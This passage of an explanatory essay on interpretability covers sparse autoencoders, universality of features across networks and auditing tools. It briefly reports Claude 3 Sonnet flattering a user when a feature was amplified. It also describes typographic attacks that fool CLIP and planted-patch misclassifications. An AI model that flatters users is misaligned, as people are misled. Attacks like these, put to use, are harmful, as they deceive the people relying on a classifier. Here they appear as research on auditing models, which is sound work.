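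This work began long before anyone analyzed InceptionV1's internals. In 1997, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the brain's first visual area represents an image as a sum of a few elements from a set with more elements than the image has dimensions. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018) applied a similar idea to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. It treated the embedding of a word with several meanings as a weighted sum of directions, one for each meaning. In 2021, a group that included Olshausen used dictionary learning on a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* cites all three.

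Neuroscientists had also found neurons with mixed responses in animals' brains. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites several such studies, and a 1981 argument by Geoffrey Hinton that what a network represents need not line up with its individual units. So the Clarity team did not discover the problem or invent the mathematics for solving it, but it had a network in which it could trace a clean feature into a mixture, and its research programme would stall until someone could separate the feature out again.

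### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a fairly simple form of dictionary learning. It rewrites a layer's activations, x, as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than neurons. The autoencoder computes the activity of feature i in one step, with weights w and a bias c:

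f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + c_i)

Training then minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of f_i × ‖d_i‖ over all features)

The first term penalizes differences between the real activations and the rewritten ones. The second penalizes total feature activity, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The second term includes the length of each direction, ‖d_i‖, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving every f and doubling every d.

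This formula has no term for meaning. The hope is that the few features that minimize it will also be the ones the network uses, but that can fail. When the car and the dog appear together in the earlier example, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87. The autoencoder can describe them as one unit of car plus one unit of dog, with a penalty of 2λ. Or it can use a separate "car with dog" feature, which reconstructs the activations equally well with a penalty of only λ. If cars and dogs often appeared together, training could reduce the total penalty by devoting one of the autoencoder's features to the pair.

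Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer language model whose 512 neurons were hard to interpret. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and focused on one with 4,096 features, many of which had a single clear subject, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. They deliberately avoided more powerful algorithms, which might have extracted features that the model itself could not access. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same method at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

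Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activations from text.

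The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by fixing a feature at a high value. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that it was an old idiom. With a feature for flattery set to five times its usual maximum, Claude called the saying brilliant. This is better evidence than a list of examples because it shows that the feature affects what the model does, although such a high value puts the model well outside its normal range.

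### Back to InceptionV1

In 2024, Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, the network where neurons with several meanings had first stood out. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* covers the five early layers that the Clarity team had studied most closely, using between two and eight times as many features as neurons. Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of each feature's activation, not just the top, to avoid the kind of mistake that Bolukbasi's group had found in BERT.

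The curve detectors were the obvious test. The ten neurons had gaps between their preferred orientations. Using the same drawn curves as the original study, Gorton found features that closely matched the known neurons and others that responded to curves in the gaps. So even the most carefully studied family in the network seems to have been incomplete, and studying its neurons for longer would not have revealed the missing features.

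The autoencoder also split neurons that had been hard to understand into separate features. The Clarity team had tried and failed to classify one neuron in the second layer, which the autoencoder divided into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and fine patterns. A boundary detector that responded more strongly when one side was fur was split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

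One neuron responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two separate curve detectors but also kept a third feature that responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that this was a fault in the autoencoder and trained two more with a larger λ. The double feature got weaker and the separate ones got stronger, presumably because the sparsity penalty is lower when one feature describes a single curve than when two do. This supports Gorton's reading, but it also shows that the features found depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

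Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers examples instead of a systematic test. The paper doesn't trace the weights that build the new curve detectors or connect them to later layers. A curve halfway between the ones that two neurons respond to most strongly probably activates both a little. An autoencoder could learn that combination as a feature even if no later neuron uses it as one. One of the Clarity team's seven arguments for the original detectors was based on how later neurons use them, and the same check would make the case for the new ones much stronger.

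### What the features leave out

Sparse autoencoders don't reproduce a layer's activations exactly, and the part they miss affects the model's predictions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, then replaced the model's activations in one layer with the autoencoder's version. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its computing power. That is a large loss from replacing a single layer, though it doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost nine tenths of its ability, because predictions improve slowly as computing power grows.

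The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the damage from using its reconstruction with the damage from setting all the layer's activations to zero. Zeroing them damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well.

The autoencoder fell well short of the standard of unchanged accuracy set by Gabriel Goh, one of the paper's authors. Smaller models have the same problem. Sharkey and colleagues report a study of GPT-2 small in which reconstructions reduced performance by 40%, or by 10% when the autoencoder was trained on task-specific data. They also cite evidence that much of the error can be predicted from the original activations, so the autoencoder is missing something systematic.

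A larger autoencoder makes a smaller error, but with enough features it could give every input its own feature and reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. Many features in large autoencoders also never become active. In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, about 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder were dead in this sense and about 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues reduced the share of dead features to 7% with better training. They also replaced the λ penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features and sets the others to zero.

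### Lists that change

Elhage and colleagues had defined a feature, roughly, as something that would reliably have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network. If features are the network's real parts, two autoencoders trained on the same network should find mostly the same features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported the opposite in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

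The list of features also depends on the autoencoder's training text. According to Sharkey and colleagues, autoencoders trained on general text mostly lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations have one. Larger autoencoders may split one feature into several narrower ones. In absorption, a related fault, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words beginning with "e" might stay inactive for "elephant" because the elephant feature already covers that word. An auditor who relied on the general feature would then miss "elephant".

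Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four popular kinds of autoencoder on these activations, setting each to the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

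When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that spreads its limit over many inputs, found only 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstructions accounted for about two thirds of the variation. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four accounted for 71% of the variation, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. This is a concern for safety because the behaviour an auditor most wants to find may well be rare.

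TopK's own weakness is that its results can depend heavily on how many features it can use at a time, and nobody knows the right number for a real model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another artificial test in which TopK found 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50.

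### Random features and simple baselines

On Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that could hardly learn. In one, the feature directions stayed at random values throughout training. In another, the weights that decide when each feature is active stayed random. A third, softer version allowed the directions to move, but only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with their random starting points. The paper's main comparison is:

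| Test | Restricted autoencoders | Ordinary autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well written descriptions predict when features are active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognizing a concept from a single feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If nearly random features do this well, high scores on these tests are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features. Among more than 70,000 features, some will match a given concept by chance.

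The comparison is harsher on sparse autoencoders than it looks, though, because on three of the four tests the close match comes from the soft version, whose directions can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to something it has learned, which is high in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions stayed fully random, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues say that they are criticizing the tests, not judging sparse autoencoders.

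Simpler methods have also done better at some practical tasks. One such method is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations labelled for one concept, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on autoencoder features seemed to have an advantage over ordinary probes, but the advantage shrank once the ordinary probes could also combine information from every token in the text.

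The gap was larger in a later comparison, where researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language and scored its answers for both language and relevance. The simple method, which takes the average activations for two sets of text and adds the difference to the model's activations, scored 84.5. The same calculation with autoencoder features scored 42.3. According to the survey, the two methods used different layers of the model, so the features may not explain the whole gap.

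### When the method is still useful

The main reply is that probes find only what someone has thought to look for. In an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Sonnet promised to "forget" a word, something it could not do. A feature for internal conflict was active just before it answered, and the researchers say they might not have predicted this. When they set the feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. To find this with a probe, they would first have had to guess that internal conflict was relevant and then collect examples of it.

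The researchers also tried making directions from the few examples they had used to pick out features. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to change the model's behaviour as expected. The comparison is fair for someone with only a handful of examples, but it provides little evidence about probes trained on hundreds. The researchers left open whether the features' advantage would matter in practice.

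By late 2026, it had become reasonable to divide the work this way. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and with a simple direction when the aim is to control a model's output. They consider an autoencoder more worthwhile for discovering unexpected features or asking many different questions of the same model. Much auditing still involves such work. But a search that finds something surprising is much easier to justify than one that finds nothing, because the autoencoder may have missed many features.

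Some researchers have meanwhile gone back to neurons. In a transformer, each layer has a block of neurons much like those in an image classifier, followed by weights that mix their activations. Earlier comparisons with autoencoder features usually used this mixed output, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue was the wrong choice in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of choosing neurons closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

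They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". When they fixed all but about 200 neurons at their averages, the model's preference was almost unchanged. The preference almost disappeared when they fixed only those 200. Unlike sparse autoencoders, neurons also need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error.

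Each of the 200 neurons may still have several meanings. A neuron that helps with grammar in this task may do something unrelated in other text, and a full account of the model would have to separate the two roles. In a single narrow task, though, the other meanings may not come up, just as neuron 4e:55 is in practice a cat detector on photographs without cars.

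## Whether findings from one network hold in others

InceptionV1 was six years old when the Clarity team published its essay on circuits, and nobody now needs to audit it. The team's findings can help with newer systems only if different networks learn much the same things and don't become harder to interpret as they improve. Olah expected both conditions to hold, at least up to a point.

Universality, the claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, was the third of three claims in *Zoom In*. Olah and his co-authors thought circuits research could survive without it but would have to be done differently. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a few models that mattered to society, study each from scratch,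 and hope that the models stopped changing every year.

### High-low frequency detectors

The team's best example, apart from curves, was a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes all fifteen, which are in mixed3a, the layer before the one containing the ten curve neurons. They are named for spatial frequency, a measure of how quickly brightness changes across an image. It is high in feathers and low in a blurred lawn.

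The photographs that excite these neurons include a hummingbird's head against an out-of-focus background, the mesh of a microphone, and the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen. The MP3 player shows that a neuron can respond to a change in texture within a single object. The researchers then drew artificial patterns, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle.

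To check that the earlier neurons for fine and smooth patterns form two groups, the team applied non-negative matrix factorization to the weights. This method approximates a large table of numbers with a few simple components. The same two groups emerged for all the detectors, and both respond to texture mostly regardless of its angle, so the detectors differ mainly in where they detect fine and smooth patterns.

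In a simplified detector for fine detail on the left, fine texture counts as +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and smooth texture counts the other way round:

| Left side | Right side | Sum | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Smooth | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Fine | Fine | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | Smooth | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | Fine | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |

Of the 20 neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to the family, eight help detect boundaries, often regardless of which side has the finer texture.

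The team found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. *Zoom In* shows both these and curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. There were even some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a dataset of photographs of scenes rather than objects.

The weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 also showed the same split into fine and smooth groups. InceptionV1 connects these layers through a narrow bottleneck, which could have produced such a tidy split by itself, but the split also appeared in networks without the bottleneck.

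### Why correlation is not enough

Olah and his co-authors called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". Other researchers had already shown that separately trained networks contain highly correlated neurons, but two neurons can respond to nearly the same photographs and still detect different things. *Zoom In* gives the example of detectors for fur texture and for dogs' bodies.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs show dogs and another 20 show cats or fur rugs. If a dog detector in one network responds to only the 100, and a fur detector in another responds to all 120, their responses have a correlation of 0.90. Someone matching neurons by correlation would probably call them the same feature, even though only the fur detector responds to cats and rugs.

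To rule this out, researchers would have to show what the neuron detects in each network, and that similar weights build it from similar parts. The comparison of high-low frequency detectors does some of this, which makes it better evidence than a correlation. But it covers only a short stretch of layers in a few convolutional networks, all trained on photographs. It also concerns a simple feature near the input, where people already expected networks to be alike. The team didn't know whether such features were typical.

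### A possible counterpart in mice

*Zoom In* also proposed a more demanding test of universality. If a feature were first discovered in artificial networks and later found in animals, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told the team that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

Ding, Tran and colleagues reported a possible match in mice, first in a 2023 preprint and then in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They recorded thousands of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while mice looked at 5,100 ImageNet photographs, and trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used feature visualization on this model to generate 20 images for each neuron that should excite it strongly but differ from one another as much as possible, much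 as Olah's group had done for the dog-fur neuron. When they showed these images to the same mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, fairly close to the 85% that the model predicted.

For many neurons, the images had two parts. A texture could shift within one part without weakening the response, but the pattern in the other had to stay fixed. About 77% of 1,200 neurons responded best to finer detail in the part that could shift. Ding and colleagues also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes of different widths and angles. The model predicted that 99.1% of the neurons would respond most to an image that contained a boundary, whereas most simulated cells of the two textbook types responded most to uniform stripes.

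The mouse neurons only partly resemble InceptionV1's detectors, which accept almost any fine texture on one side and any smooth one on the other. The neurons are more selective. Their response fell to 74% when the researchers substituted a texture made for another neuron, and the fixed part needs a particular pattern. The researchers ran the striped-bird test only in the model, which is itself a convolutional network. In an earlier draft, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), they suggested that universal representations govern both brains and artificial networks. In the published paper, they suggest only that the two may share a way of detecting boundaries, which seems about right.

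### Shared neurons in newer models

Comparing features by hand is slow, so later researchers mostly returned to measuring correlations, using far more data. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid and colleagues found individual neurons that represent the same concepts across image models with different designs and training tasks.

Language models gave a less encouraging result. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random numbers from which training began. If neurons were universal anywhere, it should have been here. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through the models and computed, for each neuron i,

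excess(i) = the average over the other models of (max ρ(i, j) − max ρ(i, j′))

Here ρ is the correlation between two sets of activations, j runs over the neurons of the other model, and j′ runs over random mixtures of its neurons. The subtraction removes the similarity that would appear even if individual neurons were no more special than random mixtures of them.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 had an excess above 0.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that the share was between 1% and 5% across the three kinds of model they tested, though they acknowledge that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. The neurons above the cut-off were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter (18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron), some responded to places in Canada or Japan, and one made an opening parenthesis less likely as the next token.

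This counts against studying language models neuron by neuron, but less so against universality. Because of superposition, two networks could learn the same features but spread them over their neurons in different ways. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports this pattern in small transformers, where the feature directions from two training runs disagree until one set of activations is rotated to line up with the other. If larger models behave the same way, methods that work on activations should transfer between networks better than methods that work on weights. That would be a problem for circuits research, which depends on reading weights.

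Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked at how the number of shared neurons changes with size. They compared language models of up to 30 billion parameters and image models of up to 5 billion, and counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's closest match. The number of shared neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N roughly as

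R = c × N^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60%. Untrained networks had hardly any matches and showed no such trend.

The researchers explain the pattern as competition among features for limited capacity. Suppose the importance of the r-th most useful feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β above 1, and the network's capacity for giving features clean neurons grows in proportion to N. The best use of that capacity is to isolate the most important features and leave the rest mixed together. The number of isolated features then grows as N^(1/β), so an α of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7. Isolated features look alike across networks, but each network mixes the remaining features differently.

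On this account, larger models would have more shared neurons, but these would make up a smaller fraction of each model. Cataloguing them could still be useful. One shared neuron picked out JavaScript from a mixed collection of code with a score of 0.98 out of 1, while an unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

### What networks share beyond single neurons

Networks can organize images in similar ways even if their individual neurons don't match. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how similar each of 162 image models' activations were for every pair in a set of 22,248 object photographs. They broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, such as one on which animals score highly, and checked how consistently each of the resulting 8,100 dimensions reappeared in the other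 models.

People then looked at the top photographs for a sample of the dimensions. They could see no common theme in 78% of the dimensions most specific to one model, compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. Most of these universal dimensions represented kinds of object rather than colour or texture, so universality extends beyond edges and curves. It also didn't depend in any obvious way on a model's design, training data, size or accuracy.

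The model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to a model's similarities as the universal ones, which is less comforting for an auditor. A researcher who studies what networks have in common will see the part of each network that is easiest to interpret, but may miss whatever is peculiar to the model that needs checking.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they improve, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of the evidence came from the way researchers had measured similarity. One popular measure, centred kernel alignment, gives unrelated networks a score that grows roughly with d/n, where d is the number of neurons in a layer and n is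 the number of inputs. Wider networks therefore look more alike. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair, which is more likely to score high by chance when there are more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs, so that one network's response to a cat might be paired with another's response to a bus, and counting only similarity above the level found in the shuffled pairs. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about neighbours survived. Two networks may agree on which pictures are most like a given picture of a beagle, though not on how close they are. Among n pictures, lists of the k nearest neighbours overlap by chance by only k/(n − 1), or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 pictures, so this measure is much harder to inflate. *From Plato to Aristotle*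 (2026) makes the related criticism that agreement about neighbours is weak evidence for the much stronger claim that networks share a common representation.

Even networks that represent their inputs similarly may process them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they took in problems similarly but reasoned about them differently. Measured by centred kernel alignment, similarity was 0.864 for untrained models and 0.612 for trained ones. The paper attributes much of the similarity to shared design, though some of it may be the kind of inflation in this measure that Gröger's group described. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared two models for writing code and found that both had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but that this circuitry sat in different layers and built up differently.

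Apparent differences between networks can also disappear on closer inspection. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that small networks trained on the same task, adding numbers as on a clock face, had learned entirely different circuits, which seemed to be a clear counterexample to universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that these networks arrange the numbers in mathematically equivalent shapes. Whether two circuits count as the same depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

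*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, distinguishes weak universality, in which networks share algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which they also share the fine details. The evidence favours something like the weak version, so someone who has studied InceptionV1 has a good idea of what to look for in another image model but still has to find it there.

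### The forecast that concepts would become clearer

Old findings would also lose much of their value if networks became steadily harder to understand as they improved. Olah predicted a more complicated path than the steady loss of clarity many people expected, and Hubinger graphed it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. He expected concepts to become clearer and more like ours as models approach human ability, then to stay clear but become increasingly alien beyond that point.

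If this is right, interpretability should get easier for a while and remain useful up to roughly human-level AI, though perhaps not far past it. Hubinger thought the final decline might disappear if AI helped the person doing the interpreting. The post gives little evidence for the forecast. Olah had found that better models tended to have clearer concepts, but the only example given is that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet. InceptionV1 is more accurate than AlexNet but has only about a ninth as many weights, so the forecast is about ability rather than size.

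Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran the most direct test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They used the task from Borowski's experiments, in which people choose which of two photographs activates a neuron more strongly. The nine models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 neurons, and about 76,000 passed the researchers' quality checks.

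People with photographs to guide them were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. The models classified between about 60% and 85% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The more accurate ones were no easier to understand from photographs and seemed harder to understand from feature visualizations.

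Even the 80% score overstates how interpretable the models are, because it was measured with the most extreme test photographs. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced these with photographs from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations, which are still very strong. Scores dropped sharply, and people using feature visualizations did little better than chance.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that individual neurons become clearer as image models improve. The forecast was about concepts, though, so the results don't refute it. A stronger model could have clearer concepts but spread each one over many neurons, and a test of single neurons would then show no progress. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that features line up with neurons. Their study also left out AlexNet, so it didn't test the comparison Olah had in mind,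 and its 13-fold range of sizes is small by current standards.

One result hinted that the forecast was right. In the two models trained on 400 million images, later layers were easier to interpret than earlier ones, and this pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on less data. One would expect later layers to represent concepts such as animals rather than edges.

The work on shared neurons suggests how the average could stay flat while some concepts became clearer. In the image models that Dravid and colleagues studied, GPT-5.4 judged whether the top 20 images for each neuron had a single theme. As the models grew, a single theme became more common among shared neurons and less common among the rest. Language models showed a similar division on a different measure, how far a neuron's effect is limited to a small set of tokens. Both measures are rough, and a judgement based on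 a neuron's strongest examples can go wrong in the same way as the early readings of BERT. But if the division is real, Olah was right about a growing number of neurons, though they are a shrinking minority of the total.

The alien concepts at the end of the forecast are harder to test, because a person who can't name a concept can't easily tell whether it is alien or just a mixture. Mahner's comparison partly tests for them. If good image models shared concepts that people lack, the comparison should have found dimensions that were universal but made no sense to the raters, and it found hardly any. But the forecast is that such concepts appear in systems that have surpassed people, so a comparison of models that recognize everyday objects may not test it.

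## Finding faults with interpretability tools: activation atlases, a game-playing agent and auditing games

Olah ranked auditing first among the four routes from interpretability to safety. The most direct test of auditing is whether anyone can use the tools to find a fault. Some researchers have searched trained networks for anything strange, while others have planted faults and counted how often people found them.

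### A map of one layer

Feature visualization usually shows one neuron at a time, but a network rarely uses a neuron alone, and nobody can look at every combination of several hundred neurons. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) covers only the combinations that real photographs produce. It compares neurons to letters, which tell a learner much less about English than common words do.

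They built an atlas of a layer in InceptionV1 in four steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network. For each one, pick a position at random, away from the edges, and record the activation of every neuron there. A layer with 512 neurons gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
2. Arrange the lists as points on a flat map with UMAP, a program that tries to keep similar lists close together.
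3. Draw a grid over the map and average the lists that fall in each cell.
4. Use feature visualization to make a small picture for each average.

In the last step, the program looks for an image whose activations h resemble the cell's average v. It could maximize h · v, the sum of the products of matching numbers, but very large activations in roughly the right direction would then beat smaller ones in exactly the right direction. Carter and colleagues therefore maximized

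(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

where cos is the cosine similarity and n sets how much direction counts. Suppose v is (1, 0). An image with activations (3, 4) has the larger product, 3 against 2 for an image with activations (2, 0). But its cosine is only 0.6, so with n at 1 it scores 1.8 and the other image scores 2.

They also labelled each cell with the category it most supports. To estimate how much an activation contributes to a category, they multiplied the activation by the rate at which the category's score rises with it, then averaged the results over the cell.

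In the atlas of layer mixed4c, the pictures change from animal heads in one corner to fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, beaches and open water. Another region contains people, although ImageNet has very few categories for them. The labels in this region are mostly for things that people wear or use, such as bow ties and flutes. The people in the pictures have similar skin colours, and the researchers suspected that this reflected the training photographs.

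An atlas can also show what the network uses to recognize one category. For "fireboat", the most important cells in the layer mixed4d form separate clusters of windows, cranes and water. The window cluster supports "streetcar" even more strongly, so the water helps the network tell fireboats from streetcars.

### Baseballs and noodles

Carter and colleagues found faults by comparing two similar categories, arranging the atlas's cells by which category each supported more. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark side showed white and red markings and supported "baseball" more than any other category. The researchers guessed that the network was using the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to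 "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* compares "frying pan" with "wok" and reports noodles on the wok side, presumably because more of the training photographs showed noodles in woks than in frying pans. Adding noodles to the corner of an image made the network misclassify it 45% of the time. Some patches based on a reused detector, like the baseball, worked up to 93% of the time.

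The researchers tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 images to check that they had not just picked lucky photographs. The patches changed the classification to the intended category in about 40% of images, or about half when the researchers chose the best size and corner for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, in case a patch worked just by covering something important.

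This is better evidence than a plausible reading of a picture, because the researchers predicted how the network would fail and then made it fail. They acknowledged that other methods find much more effective patches, that many comparisons reveal no such weakness, and that a systematic search would probably need a different approach. But generating a patch automatically doesn't show why it works. Someone who knows that the network associates woks with noodles can look for similar shortcuts elsewhere, and OpenAI pointed out that bias in a model can have the same structure.

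The atlas is seriously limited as an auditing tool because it shows only activations that the sampled photographs produce. It won't reveal a fault that depends on something absent from those photographs. Averaging can also hide a rare pattern inside a cell. The atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare, because similar features end up in unrelated places on the two maps.

### A classifier that reads

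OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the internet, had stranger faults. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in CLIP's last layers that respond to a subject in almost any form. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". Neuroscientists had found similar neurons in people in 2005, including one that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

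These neurons were unusually easy to interpret. The researchers checked 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged that 76% had a clear meaning and another 18% had several. They mostly used the old tools, feature visualization and dataset examples.

A neuron that treats a word and an object alike gives anyone with a pen a way to fool the model. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a neuron for finance responds both to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog makes CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Handwritten labels on ordinary objects often worked too. To measure this, the researchers printed a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used a simple classifier built on CLIP's activations:

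| Text added | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. The most successful attack in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* worked 97% of the time.

Interpretability was only partly responsible for these attacks. The researchers found the ones with "trash", "meow" and dollar signs by looking for neurons that respond to particular text, and few people would have guessed "meow" otherwise. But they found "shark" by trying the names of ImageNet categories. According to the article's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he suggested the attacks after the discovery that it used text to classify images.

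The neurons also revealed associations that a test of accuracy could easily miss. One neuron for the Middle East was associated with terrorism, and another responded both to dark-skinned people and to gorillas. An auditor who finds such a neuron knows what to test, though the neuron doesn't prove that the model will treat anyone unfairly. Auditors who check only single neurons can also miss abilities that the model has. CLIP could often recognize photographs taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, yet the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron.

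### An agent that plays CoinRun

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to a small agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past saws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates a new layout for every level.

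The agent is a convolutional network that sees one frame of 64 by 64 pixels at a time and has no memory. It outputs a probability for each of nine actions, along with a value that roughly estimates its chance of finishing the level. The researchers wanted to know which objects on the screen raised or lowered this value.

They used a form of attribution called integrated gradients on one of the hidden layers. If A is the layer's activations and F is the part of the network that turns them into a value, the attribution is

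A × (the average of F's gradient at αA, as α goes from 0 to 1)

with a separate result for each activation. The average is needed because an activation can matter a great deal without its latest increase mattering at all. Imagine a coin neuron that adds to the value until its activation reaches 1 and then has no further effect:

F(a) = min(a, 1)

If the activation is 2, the gradient is 0, and multiplying the two would give the coin an attribution of 0. As the activation rises from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct.

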